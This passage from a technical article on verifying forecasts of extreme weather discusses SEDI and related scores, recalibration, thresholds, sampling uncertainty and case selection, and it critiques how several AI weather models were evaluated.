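Besides changing forecasts at random, forecasters can hedge by choosing the probability cut-off for warnings that gives the best expected score. For the EDS, any probability above zero is enough to warn, which amounts to always warning. For EDI and SEDI, the best cut-off is typically above zero and depends in a complicated way on the counts already in the table. A forecaster whose employer has set a different cut-off could still improve their expected score by ignoring it.

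Another weakness of EDI is that it equals 1 whenever there are no misses and the other three cells are nonzero. A forecaster who warned of a tornado in all of Finley's cases except one without a tornado would have 51 hits, 2,751 false alarms and a perfect EDI. SEDI is undefined for that table. Both indices are harder to hedge than the EDS, but hedging is still possible.

### Misses, false alarms and empty cells

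In Finley's table, turning one miss into a hit raises SEDI by 0.014, while turning one false alarm into a correct negative raises it by 0.0008. Finley would have to eliminate 17 of his 72 false alarms to gain as much as from one extra hit. Most of the difference arises because there were only 51 tornado cases and 2,752 tornado-free ones, so one extra hit changes the hit rate far more than one fewer false alarm changes the false alarm rate.

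This unequal treatment may suit tornado warnings. Hogan and colleagues preferred a score that treats misses and false alarms alike for cloud forecasts, but accepted that unequal treatment can be justified when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, and gave tornadoes as their example. However, the relative weight SEDI gives the two errors comes from its formula and the counts, and nobody chose it to match the harm from a missed tornado or a needless evacuation. The issue is less visible after recalibration because misses and false alarms are then equal in number.

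If any of the four cells is zero, SEDI is undefined because its formula requires the logarithm of zero. This is likely when events are rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 cases have the event and someone issues 10 warnings at random, the chance of no hits is about 90%.

Some software returns a number anyway. The code for yardstick's *Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index*, as of April 2026, replaces a rate of exactly 0 with 0.000000001 and a rate of exactly 1 with a value just as close to 1. The random forecaster with no hits then gets a SEDI of −0.64, which looks like a serious failure but is the usual result of guessing. A forecaster with five hits, five misses and no false alarms gets 0.94. That score would be 0.91 if the replacement value were one in a million, and 0.83 if the forecaster had one false alarm. A SEDI from a table with an empty cell therefore depends partly on the replacement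 value the programmer chose, and an average over many locations may include many such scores.

### Two formulas under one name

EDI and SEDI have such similar names that it is easy to print the wrong formula. In *YingLong-weather*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present an AI model that forecasts surface weather on a 3 km grid for two regions of North America. They compare its strong-wind forecasts with those of WRF-ARW, a physics-based regional model, using thresholds of 10.8 m/s in the flatter region and 17.2 m/s in the mountainous one. They report that YingLong has the higher SEDI overall, but the formula in their supplement, (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H), is the one for EDI.

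If they calculated the score as printed, their values are not comparable with SEDI values from other papers. The ranking could also be affected. YingLong had a lower hit rate than WRF-ARW and a lower false-alarm ratio, and in that situation EDI and SEDI can disagree, as in this invented example:

| | H | F | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder forecast | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.708 |
| More cautious forecast | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.676 | 0.701 |

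EDI favours the cautious forecast, while SEDI favours the bolder one. The gaps here are small, so if YingLong clearly led on one index, it would probably lead on the other too. Readers can quickly check any formula or program against Finley's table, which should give an SEDI of 0.753 and an EDI of 0.717.

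## Choosing thresholds and recalibrating before the index is computed

The SEDI formula works for any contingency table without empty cells, but Ferro and Stephenson recommend using it only on recalibrated forecasts, which predict as many events as were observed. Skipping recalibration can raise or lower the score considerably.

### Setting the two thresholds

For a quantity such as wind speed, recalibration works like this:

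1. Choose the share p of cases that will count as events, such as the windiest 2%.
2. Set the observed threshold at the value that the observations exceed in a share p of cases.
3. Set the forecast threshold at the value that the forecasts exceed in the same share of cases, even if this is a different wind speed.
4. Fill in the contingency table, calculate SEDI, and report the frequency bias of the original forecasts beside it.

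Suppose the wind exceeds 25 m/s on 20 days out of 1,000. A forecast that is generally too weak exceeds 25 m/s on only 5 days, but it exceeds 21 m/s on 20 days. The observed threshold is 25 m/s in both columns:

| | Forecast threshold 25 m/s | Forecast threshold 21 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 11 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9 |
| Misses | 16 | 9 |
| Correct negatives | 979 | 971 |
| Frequency bias | 0.25 | 1 |
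| SEDI | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The score of 0.63 combines the effects of two faults, weak winds and misplaced storms. Ferro and Stephenson would report the score of 0.80, which measures placement, along with the original frequency bias of 0.25.

When the forecast and observed totals are equal, a + b = a + c, so there are as many false alarms as misses. In n cases, there are (1 − H)pn misses and F(1 − p)n false alarms. Setting these equal gives the formula that already appeared in the Eskdalemuir example:

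F = p(1 − H) / (1 − p)

In the example, this is 0.02 × 0.45 / 0.98 = 0.0092, which matches 9 false alarms in 980 days without the event.

Once p is fixed, the hit rate therefore determines the whole table except the total number of cases. SEDI then ranks forecasts of the same event in the same order as the hit rate or the CSI, and its advantage is in comparing events with different base rates. The hit rate is also easier to interpret, because it now equals the share of forecast events that happened.

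Ferro and Stephenson recommend recalibrating mainly because of how the scores behave as events become rarer. For recalibrated forecasts, SEDI approaches λ, the measure of extremal dependence, under fairly weak assumptions. For raw forecasts, they show that the limit of the older EDS depends on how the frequency bias changes. The limit may still be meaningful if the bias approaches a positive constant, but it can be meaningless if the bias keeps drifting. They advise recalibrating for both scores.

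Forecasts damped by squared-error training have exactly this kind of drifting bias. In the normal case with a correlation of 0.8, the scores are:

| Base rate | Frequency bias of the damped forecast | SEDI with the same threshold for both | SEDI after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Stretching the damped forecast to its full spread would raise its score from the value in the third column to the value in the fourth without adding any information. The gain grows as the event becomes rarer, so someone who skipped recalibration could easily mistake stronger extremes for better-placed ones.

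### Twenty false alarms for every hit

A forecast that predicts the event too often can look better than it should. Suppose the hit rate is 0.5 and the false-alarm rate is 0.01. SEDI is then 0.77 at any base rate, because it depends only on those two numbers. In 100,000 cases, the warnings turn out as follows:

| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right | Frequency bias |
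|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 900 | 85% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 34% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 999 | 5% | 10.5 |

The forecast in the last row gives 20 false alarms for each hit and predicts the event more than ten times too often. Ferro and Stephenson would raise the warning threshold until only 100 warnings remained before computing SEDI, so the false alarms are a weaker objection to the index than they seem.

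Recalibration's effect on the score depends on how quickly the hit rate falls as the threshold rises. A common textbook model assumes that the forecast variable is normally distributed before both events and non-events, with the same spread but a lower mean before non-events. Under that model, the hit rate falls to 0.20 and SEDI to 0.64, with about four false alarms per hit. If the system's ROC curve instead follows a SEDI contour, the hit rate falls only to 0.36 and SEDI stays at 0.77. Recalibration therefore doesn't guarantee a lower score, and readers need the original frequency bias to see that the system issued too many warnings.

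A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth having. *Verification of extreme weather events* (Magnusson, Haiden and Richardson, 2014), an ECMWF report, supplements SEDI with potential economic value, which needs no recalibration and assumes that a user can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. In the last row of the table, acting on all 1,049 warnings costs 1,049C and prevents 50 losses, which is better than never acting if C is less than 4.8% of L. SEDI is 0.77 in both the first and last rows, but in the first row acting is better whenever C is less than 85% of L. Moving a car off a flood plain might meet the 4.8% limit, while evacuating a hospital probably would not.

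### When recalibration is impossible or unwanted

Recalibration is impossible for yes-or-no warnings such as Finley's and hard for forecasts with many identical values, such as cloud fraction. Ferro and Stephenson advise against using the EDS in such cases. SEDI is safer because random guessing still scores zero in a large sample. But without recalibration, SEDI describes one set of warnings at one level of caution, and it should not be read as an estimate of extremal dependence.

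Recalibration is unwanted when users act on the number in the forecast. If a port stops its cranes whenever the forecast exceeds 25 m/s, the weak forecast in the first example gives it 4 useful warnings. The 11 hits at 21 m/s help only if the port changes its rule. A recalibrated score can't show this problem, because the score would stay the same if every forecast were multiplied by 0.8.

The adjustment also uses information that a forecaster wouldn't have had, because the evaluator sets the forecast threshold after seeing how many events occurred. Magnusson and colleagues therefore describe recalibrated results as potential rather than actual skill. A forecasting centre can realise some of that potential by running its current model on past dates to learn how often the model's forecasts exceed each value. At the time of the 2014 report, ECMWF did this once a week, with five runs for the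 same date in each of the past 20 years.

### Fixed amounts or local percentiles

The threshold for an event can be a fixed amount, such as a wind speed of 16 m/s, or a percentile of the local climate. Magnusson and colleagues note that fixed amounts may be more relevant to damage. However, damage also depends on the local climate, since buildings and vegetation adapt to it. Percentiles account for this adaptation and also make the number of events similar across regions and seasons.

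A severe storm around the North Sea on 28 October 2013 illustrates the difference between a fixed threshold and a local percentile. Wind above 16 m/s occurred mainly over the sea, where this speed is about the 98th percentile for October. When the threshold was instead the local 98th percentile everywhere, the event also extended over land. The fixed threshold might suit a study of danger to ships, but it would miss much of the storm's effect on people ashore.

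Local percentiles also help when a model's grid cell and a weather station don't represent the same thing. At midday in July, the 90th percentile of temperature at Heathrow Airport is 26 °C, but only 23.5 °C in ECMWF's model for the nearest grid point. The model may be too cool, or the airfield may warm up more than its surroundings on sunny days. If the threshold were 26 °C for both, the model would miss many of Heathrow's hot days. When each is compared with its own 90th percentile instead, a forecast of 24 °C counts as a forecast of unusual heat.

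Some of these gaps are very large. In August, the 98th percentile of wind speed exceeds 14 m/s at some Alpine stations where the model's is below 4 m/s. Percentile thresholds make strong-wind events comparably frequent in the model and the observations, but the model's grid smooths out the mountains, so its windiest days may still not match those at the summit.

Raising the event threshold, whichever kind is used, changes the forecasting problem as well as the base rate. Recalibration then moves the forecast threshold too, so the evaluator is comparing two warning systems on two kinds of event.

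### Skill that comes from the climate

Fixed thresholds can make forecasts look skilful when an evaluator combines places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006) put the issue in the title of a paper, *Measuring forecast skill: Is it real skill or is it the varying climatology?* Suppose that wind exceeds 15 m/s on 20% of days at a coastal station and 1% of days at an inland one. A forecaster who knows these percentages, but nothing about the weather on any particular day, issues warnings at random with the same frequencies. The expected results over 10,000 days at each station are:

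| | Coast | Inland | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 400 | 1 | 401 |
| False alarms | 1,600 | 99 | 1,699 |
| Misses | 1,600 | 99 | 1,699 |
| Correct negatives | 6,400 | 9,801 | 16,201 |
| Hit rate | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SEDI | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The forecaster has no skill at either station but gets a SEDI of 0.19 when the two are combined. Most of the events and warnings are on the coast, while the inland station adds thousands of easy correct negatives. If the evaluator instead combined the coastal station with 19 places where the wind never reaches 15 m/s and the forecaster never warns, SEDI would be 0.51.

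Setting each station's threshold so that the event is equally common everywhere solves this problem. If both stations used their own 98th percentile, random warnings on 2% of days would score zero at each station and also when combined. Recalibration doesn't solve it, because the random forecaster already predicts exactly as many events as occur, at each station and overall.

Seasons have the same effect. With one temperature threshold for the whole year, nearly all hot days fall in summer, and a forecaster who knows only the date will score above zero. A separate threshold for each month removes most of this advantage.

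### How studies set their thresholds

Magnusson and colleagues followed Ferro and Stephenson's advice closely. They scored forecasts against about 1,600 European stations for wind and temperature and 1,100 for rain, and calculated each station's climate separately for every calendar month. They recalibrated for each threshold and each three-month season by varying the forecast percentile until misses equalled false alarms. They also reported frequency bias. To get enough events, they recalibrated all stations together, so too many forecast events in one country could still offset too few in another.

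They concentrated on the 98th percentile, which the weather exceeds on one day in 50. They acknowledge that this is not severe weather in many places, but higher thresholds had too few events for robust results.

*FuXi-Extreme*, an AI weather model from 2023, adopted the ECMWF report's approach to local thresholds. Its SEDI thresholds are the 90th, 95th, 98th and 99.5th percentiles of reanalysis data from 1993 to 2016, calculated for each grid point, month and time of day. Its CSI scores use fixed thresholds, such as 25 mm of rain in six hours. The paper does not mention recalibration.

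This omission matters because FuXi-Extreme adds sharper detail to the forecasts of an earlier model, FuXi, whose extremes were too weak. In the paper, the two models have nearly the same SEDI at the 90th percentile, and FuXi-Extreme's lead grows at higher percentiles. Stretching a damped forecast would produce a similar pattern, as in the normal case above. FuXi-Extreme may also place extremes better, but unless the evaluators recalibrated both models, readers can't tell from the published scores whether its lead comes from better placement or just from stronger extremes.

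*Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rainfall amounts, such as 200 mm per day, as thresholds throughout. It applies the same threshold to the model's estimates and to the observations, so it does not recalibrate. The AI model downscales ERA5 data from a grid of about 25 km to daily rainfall on a grid of about 4 km. For each grid cell, it gives four quantiles of the possible rainfall, the highest being the 99.9th percentile.

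A 99.9th percentile should exceed the actual rainfall almost every time, so frequent false alarms are likely. The study's main comparison lists hits and SEDI but not false alarms, though the published SEDI values allow an estimate of them if SEDI covers all the land cells and days in the test data. At 200 mm per day, the highest quantile has an estimated 10 false alarms per hit in Florida and 20 in Texas. In California, it detects 534 of 537 events and has a SEDI of 0.998, but it has an estimated 500 to 1,400 false alarms per hit. The range is wide because, when SEDI is so close to 1, a small rounding difference changes the estimate a lot.

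The same arithmetic shows that the study's comparison model, which gives a single rainfall value, predicts 200 mm days in Florida about a tenth as often as they occur. The 99.9th percentile exceeds 200 mm about nine times too often, so its much higher SEDI partly reflects how much more often it predicts such days. Najafi and colleagues suggest the highest quantile for emergency management, where many false alarms may be acceptable. To find out which output better predicts where heavy rain falls, however, they would need to raise the threshold for the percentile and lower it for the single-value model until each predicted as many events as occurred.

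*PARDIG* (2026) also uses fixed rain-rate thresholds, from 0.2 to 50 mm per hour, but its developers adjusted the rainfall estimates in advance. The model gives a probability for each range of rain rates, and the developers chose how high the probability must be to assign each rate, from 0.32 at 1 mm per hour down to 0.16 at 25 mm per hour. They chose these values so that rain rates occur about as often in the estimates as in the satellite radar data used for training. This resembles recalibration, except that the estimates were matched to the satellite data and are scored against independent ground radars. The paper's evaluation protocol mentions no further adjustment.

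The early adjustment seems to carry over fairly well. Against European radar at 4 mm per hour, PARDIG detects 32% of events, and 34% of the events it predicts are correct. The ratio of the two gives a frequency bias of 0.94. IMERG Final, a widely used NASA satellite product, detects 26% of events, and 21% of its predictions are correct, which gives a frequency bias of 1.24. PARDIG does better on both percentages, and the paper reasonably concludes that PARDIG's advantage comes from placing rain more accurately as well as from predicting it at the right frequency. The comparison with ERA5 is less clear for heavy rain, because ERA5 hardly ever produces it, so a score at the same threshold mostly reflects that shortage.

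## How sample size, clustering and small displacements affect the scores

Recalibration stops frequency bias from distorting SEDI, but two models' scores can still differ by chance, because the score for a rare event depends on the few cases in which it happened.

### The standard error of SEDI

A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between samples of the same size. Ferro and Stephenson calculate it for SEDI with the delta method, which multiplies the standard error of the hit rate by the slope of the score, meaning the change in SEDI per unit change in the hit rate. For recalibrated forecasts, only the hit rate varies, because it fixes the false-alarm rate once the base rate is set. With A = ln[F(1 − H)], B = ln[H(1 − F)] and pn events, the formulas are:

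slope = 2 |A (1 + HF / [(1 − H)(1 − F)]) + 2HB / (1 − H)| / [H (A + B)²]

standard error = slope × √(H(1 − H) / pn)

With 100 events in 1,000 cases, H = 0.55 and F = 0.05, SEDI is 0.71. Multiplying the slope, 1.04, by the standard error of the hit rate, 0.050, gives a standard error of about 0.05 for SEDI. An approximate 95% interval, two standard errors either side, runs from 0.60 to 0.81.

SEDI's standard error depends far more on the number of events than on the number of cases. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6, a base rate of 1% gives 10 events in 1,000 cases, and SEDI is 0.64 with a standard error of 0.14. To distinguish scores of 0.6 and 0.7 on separate samples, each sample would need about 160 independent events, or about 44 years of daily forecasts at one location at this base rate.

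### Events that come in clusters

The formula assumes that events are independent, but neighbouring grid points often belong to the same storm. Suppose the 100 events are grid points in ten independent storms, and the forecast tends to catch or miss each storm as a whole. The sample then effectively contains only 10 events, so the standard error grows by a factor of √10, to 0.16. The 95% interval would run from 0.38 to 1.03. SEDI cannot exceed 1, so the approximation is not valid here.

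A forecast may also catch part of a storm. If each storm covers m points and hits within a storm have correlation r, the effective number of events is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 100 events count as about 18, and the standard error is 0.12.

In the two-year test by Magnusson and colleagues, some 1,600 stations over 731 days give about 23,000 wind events above the 98th percentile. This raw count is misleading because each station has only about 15 event days, and one large storm affects many stations at once.

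Events also cluster in time. Stephenson and colleagues found an EDS of about 0.35 for persistence forecasts at Eskdalemuir. If κ is 1, this implies fairly mild clustering, with about 11% of the wettest 1% of periods directly following another such period, compared with 1% by chance.

Block resampling estimates the standard error without requiring a value for r:

1. Divide the test period into blocks longer than a typical storm, such as five days, and keep all the grid points or stations in a block together.
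2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as long as the original.
3. Recalibrate the forecasts in the new sample and compute SEDI.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error.

Resampling individual grid points instead of whole blocks would break up the storms and make the score look far too certain. Resampling whole blocks still gives a poor estimate of the uncertainty if the test period contains only a few storms, because every sample reuses the same ones.

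### Comparing two models on the same cases

Two models that forecast the same days face the same storms, so they share much of the luck. Here is an invented comparison over 100 independent events:

| | Model B hits | Model B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A hits** | 43 | 14 |
| **Model A misses** | 4 | 39 |

The hit rates are 0.57 for A and 0.47 for B. If the models had faced separate sets of 100 events, the difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.07 and could easily be due to chance. When both models face the same 100 events, only the 18 on which they disagree affect the difference, and its standard error drops to 0.04. A detected 14 of those 18 events and B detected 4. If each model were equally likely to be the one that detected each event, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. To keep the comparison paired in block resampling, the evaluator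 applies each draw of blocks to both models and records the difference in SEDI.

Magnusson and colleagues used a paired comparison to track progress from 2002 to 2013. They took the SEDI of ECMWF's operational forecasts and subtracted the SEDI of forecasts made with ERA-Interim, a reanalysis system that did not change over the period. Both sets of forecasts covered the same weather, so a growing gap suggests that the operational forecasts improved, not that the weather became easier to predict. The gap grew faster at the 98th percentile than at the 50th or 80th, but the results were noisy and varied more between years at higher percentiles. A safer conclusion, which they draw at one point, is that forecasts of extremes improved at least as much as forecasts of ordinary weather.

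### One storm at the top of the distribution

RQE has a similar problem at its highest levels, since the roughly 104 grid points above a global map's 99.99th percentile often lie in a single storm. In the earlier four-level example, the wind rises from 24 m/s at the 99.9th percentile to 30 m/s at the 99.99th, so each tenfold drop in exceedance probability adds 6 m/s. If the 104 points were independent, the number above a given speed would vary by about 10% by chance, which would move the top quantile by only 0.25 m/s. If they all came from one storm, doubling its area would move the quantile by 1.8 m/s.

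Some of this variation cancels because the same storm is usually in both the forecast and the reference, but the error in forecasting that one storm remains. Averaging over the 50 levels doesn't remove that error, because the points above the 99.99th percentile also lie above every lower level.

*FourCastNet* bases the two-day spacing of its starting dates on a rough estimate of how long wind and rain take to become uncorrelated with their earlier values. Two days may be enough for the wind at one location, but a large storm can last longer as it moves. The paper's example, Super Typhoon Mangkhut in September 2018, developed over four days and could have affected the top quantiles of two or three maps in a row. Block resampling would account for this dependence between maps, if each draw keeps the forecast and reference maps for the same date together.

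*FourCastNet* used 2018 because IFS forecasts for that year were readily available, and both *Kunyu* and Xu and colleagues used the same year. Their agreement that many AI models underestimate extremes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across three separate years would be.

### Empty cells

With few events, one cell of the contingency table is often empty, which leaves SEDI undefined. A study that scores each grid point separately might have only seven events at each. If the true hit rate were 0.32, the forecast would have no hits at about 7% of grid points by chance. Leaving those points out of the average would make the forecast look better than it is.

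A common fix is to add a small count to every cell. For the earlier forecaster with 10 warnings, 10 events and no hits in 1,000 cases, the result depends on the fix:

| Fix | SEDI |
|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to every cell | 0.19 |
| Add 0.1 to every cell | 0.00 |
| Replace the hit rate of 0 with 0.000000001 | −0.64 |

Adding 0.5 makes a forecast that missed every event look skilful, but it changes SEDI by only about 0.001 in the table with 100 events.

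Pooling stations or seasons puts more cases in the cells of the contingency table, but it hides differences between those stations or seasons. The online guide *Forecast verification* warns that pooling can also bias the results toward the most heavily sampled conditions, such as regions with many stations. Magnusson and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting stations according to their density.

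Lowering the threshold provides more events, but they are milder and may be easier to forecast. In the ECMWF report's four-day forecasts, SEDI generally fell as the percentile rose, and it fell faster above the 95th. A score at the 90th percentile could therefore overstate the skill of forecasts at the 99th.

### Borrowing strength from milder events

The model that Ferro published in 2007 uses milder events more systematically. It assumes that the share of hits follows the power law κp^(1/η), fits both parameters where events are plentiful, and uses the curve to estimate the hit rate where they are scarce. Friederichs (2016), in *Prediction and verification of extremes*, sets out the calculation:

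1. Measure the rarity of each forecast and observation as in the earlier derivation, but with natural logarithms, so that a value exceeded one time in 10 gets 2.30 instead of 1. Keep the smaller number of each pair and call it z.
2. Choose a threshold w and count the cases in which z exceeds it. Call this number m, out of n cases.
3. Estimate η as the average amount by which those m values exceed w, or as 1 if the average is larger.
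4. Estimate κ as (m/n) × exp(w/η).

Suppose a sample has 1,000 cases and w is 2.30, which marks the top 10%. In 56 cases, the forecast and the observation are both in the top 10%, and the z values of these cases exceed w by 0.8 on average. Then η is 0.8, κ is about 1, and the curve gives a hit rate of 0.18 at a base rate of 0.1%. The sample would contain only one event at that base rate, so a hit rate estimated by direct counting could only be 0 or 1.

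The estimate from the curve is still rough. With 56 cases, η has a standard error of about 0.11, and shifting it by that much either way gives a hit rate of 0.07 or 0.35. A lower w would bring in more cases, but the power law may not hold for milder events. In Cooley's simulation of normal pairs, for example, the estimate of η was well below the true value. Ferro also simulated normal pairs and concludes that the model gives more precise estimates than direct counting. The standard error above assumes independent cases, so clustered data still require block resampling.

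### A storm in the next grid cell

A contingency table gives no credit for a forecast that is only slightly displaced. If a forecast puts a storm one grid cell too far east, the table records a miss where the storm occurred and a false alarm in the next cell. Forecasting no storm at all would give only the miss. This is the same double penalty as before, but with counts instead of squared errors. It affected ECMWF's forecast of the North Sea storm of 28 October 2013, which two and a half days ahead placed the storm somewhat too far west, producing false alarms to the west and misses to the east.

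The double penalty can favour a blurred forecast over a sharp one. Suppose a storm with 30 m/s winds will hit one of three neighbouring cells, with a probability of 0.4 for the middle cell and 0.3 for each of the others. The wind elsewhere is 10 m/s. A sharp forecast simulates one possible outcome, with a full-strength storm in a cell drawn at random with the same probabilities. A blurred forecast gives each cell its average wind, which is 18 m/s in the middle and 16 m/s on either side. Over many maps of 50 cells each, the expected results are:

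| | Sharp forecast | Blurred forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate with a 25 m/s threshold | 0.34 | 0 |
| Hit rate after recalibration | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| SEDI after recalibration | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Relative error of the maximum wind | 0 | −40% |

After recalibration, the blurred forecast warns only for the middle cell, the most likely one, and gets the higher SEDI. At a fixed threshold of 25 m/s, the blurred forecast never warns. The sharp forecast gets a perfect RQE wherever it puts the storm, because RQE does not depend on position.

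Subich and colleagues point out that a finer-resolution model can misplace more detail, which makes it harder to show that the finer model is better. They also describe how GraphCast's developers compared models after optimal blurring to check that GraphCast's advantage did not come from smoothness alone.

Neighbourhood methods address the problem by comparing small areas instead of single cells. One of them, the fractions skill score, uses the share of cells above the threshold in a window around each point. With f for the forecast share and o for the observed share, it is

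score = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

Suppose a storm occupies one cell in a row of cells, and the forecast puts it one cell too far east. The score is 0 with a one-cell window, 0.67 with three cells and 0.80 with five. The online guide's threshold for a useful forecast is 0.5 plus half the base rate, which this forecast reaches with a three-cell window.

With this tolerance, a forecast of a storm somewhere within 50 km may score well without helping a particular town. Random forecasts also get more hits, because a storm somewhere in the window is more common than a storm in one cell. Scores for different window sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

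Most methods for comparing whole maps also require observations without gaps, often from radar or satellites, according to *Forecast verification*, a 2008 review by Casati and colleagues. Some neighbourhood methods avoid this requirement by comparing observations from a single station with the forecast points around it.

### Errors in the observations

Errors in the observations can make a correct forecast look wrong. For rare events, even a small error rate on ordinary days matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 days have a gale, and a faulty instrument also reports one on 1% of the other 980 days. That adds about 10 false gales, so a perfect forecast would seem to miss a third of the roughly 30 reported.

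Rounding the observations also affects the scores. Observers at Eskdalemuir typically recorded rain to the nearest millimetre, which Ferro and Stephenson give as one reason the EDS oscillates at low thresholds. European weather stations report wind speeds as whole numbers, so an exact 98th percentile may not exist. If 3% of reports exceed 11 m/s and 1.5% exceed 12 m/s, no threshold selects exactly the top 2%. Adding a small random number to each report would smooth the distribution, but Magnusson and colleagues did not do this.

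Removing bad observations can introduce bias. Forecasting centres check observations against short-range forecasts before using them in their models. In verification, the same check might discard genuine extremes that the forecast missed. Magnusson and colleagues removed only values that were clearly unphysical.

Scoring a forecast against a reanalysis hides any errors the two share, such as smoothed peaks. Magnusson and colleagues warn about this when the forecast and analysis come from the same system, especially near the surface. The problem also affects AI models trained on ERA5. *FourCastNet* used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 for training and from 2018 for testing, so the test data had the same systematic errors as the training data.

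Xu and colleagues report SEDI values mostly above 0.95 for their model's six-hour forecasts of surface wind, with ERA5 as the reference. In the ECMWF report, the ERA-Interim reanalysis scored no better against European stations than a three-day HRES forecast for extreme wind, or a four-day one for extreme heat, so an AI model that reproduced ERA-Interim perfectly would have scored no better. ERA5 has a finer grid and is probably closer to the stations, but a SEDI of 0.95 against ERA5 is still weak evidence of the score against measured wind. According to the online guide, observation errors can be ignored when they are much smaller than the forecast errors. This condition is unlikely to hold for six-hour forecasts that match ERA5 so closely.

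## Scoring only the events that happened, and how the choice of score changes the ranking

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster. A study does much the same if it averages forecast error over only the cases in which an extreme occurred. This favours the forecasters who predict extremes most often.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose that over 1,000 days the wind is 10 m/s on 980 days, 26 m/s on 10 days and 34 m/s on 10 days, and that anything above 25 m/s counts as a storm. Three people forecast the wind:

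- An alarmist forecasts 30 m/s every day.
- An informed forecaster narrows the storms down to 40 days, half of which turn out stormy. The forecast is 20 m/s on those 40 days, which is their average wind, and 10 m/s on the rest.
- An optimist forecasts 10 m/s every day.

| | Mean squared error on the 20 storm days | Mean squared error on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 16 | 392 |
| Informed forecaster | 116 | 4.3 |
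| Optimist | 416 | 8.3 |

The alarmist easily wins on storm days without looking at a weather map. Forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error, and the mean wind on storm days is 30 m/s. This is E[Y | Y > t], the expected wind Y given that it exceeds the threshold t. The alarmist can forecast 30 m/s every day without penalty because calm days aren't scored.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), writing that if evaluators look only at catastrophes, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Judging yes-or-no forecasts by their hit rate alone also rewards this strategy.

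The problem arises even if nobody exaggerates. On the informed forecaster's 40 days, the average forecast and the average wind are both 20 m/s. On the 20 of those days that turn out stormy, the forecast is still 20 m/s but the wind averages 30 m/s, so the forecasts look 10 m/s too low. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) makes the general point that sorting cases by their outcome biases the evaluation.

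The bias gets worse as the threshold rises. In the normal case with a correlation of 0.8, compare the damped forecast with its stretched version, which contains the same information. When the outcome is y standard deviations above average, the damped forecast falls short by 0.36y on average and the stretched one by 0.20y. Their root-mean-square errors (RMSE), in standard deviations, are:

| Cases counted | Damped forecast | Stretched forecast |
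|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Top 5% of outcomes | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Top 0.1% of outcomes | 1.31 | 0.90 |

The damped forecast is 5% better overall, but 22% worse on the top 5% of outcomes and 45% worse on the top 0.1%. AI models trained on squared error produce damped forecasts, so a study that scores only observed extremes puts them at a disadvantage.

### Two studies with opposite answers

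In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. Across 244,450 grid cells and 732 times, about one case in 1,100 was a heat record.

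Over all cases, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. Over the records alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, and the results for 2018 were similar. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement (KIT, 2026) that "for the most extreme and potentially high-impact events, physics-based models remain indispensable".

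Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, had reached a more favourable verdict on AI. They compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the same fields as HRES, using 702 starting times in 2020. Their extremes were the top 5% and top 1% of all values worldwide (for cold, the bottom 5% and 1%). These are the RMSEs for three-day forecasts:

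| Extreme | Share of cases | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | HRES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 5% | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Heat (°C) | 1% | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.67 |
| Wind (m/s) | 5% | 1.87 | 1.74 | 1.89 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1% | 2.25 | 2.09 | 2.24 |
| Cold (°C) | 5% | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| Cold (°C) | 1% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.91 |

GraphCast's error is 12% smaller than HRES's on the hottest 5%, but only 5% smaller on the hottest 1%. On the coldest 1%, HRES has the smaller error, though Olivetti and Messori suspect that many of those cases come from Antarctica, where the AI models do poorly. The ranking also depends on the forecast range. At ten days, GraphCast is still ahead on the hottest 5% (2.48 °C against 2.65 °C), but HRES is marginally ahead for wind.

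Both studies selected cases by what happened, so the forecaster's dilemma affects both and cannot explain the disagreement by itself. The designs differ in at least three other ways:

- **Rarity:** An event in the top 5% is about 55 times as common as a heat record in the other study, and the handicap for damped forecasts is smaller at lower thresholds.
- **Location:** The hottest 5% of values worldwide come largely from hot places. An ordinary afternoon in a desert can qualify, and forecasting it takes little skill. A record is unusual for its own location and month.
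- **Reference and grid:** Olivetti and Messori scored every model against ERA5 on a coarse 1.5° grid. Zhang and colleagues used a 0.25° grid and, in their main comparison, scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting fields.

### How much the record study can show

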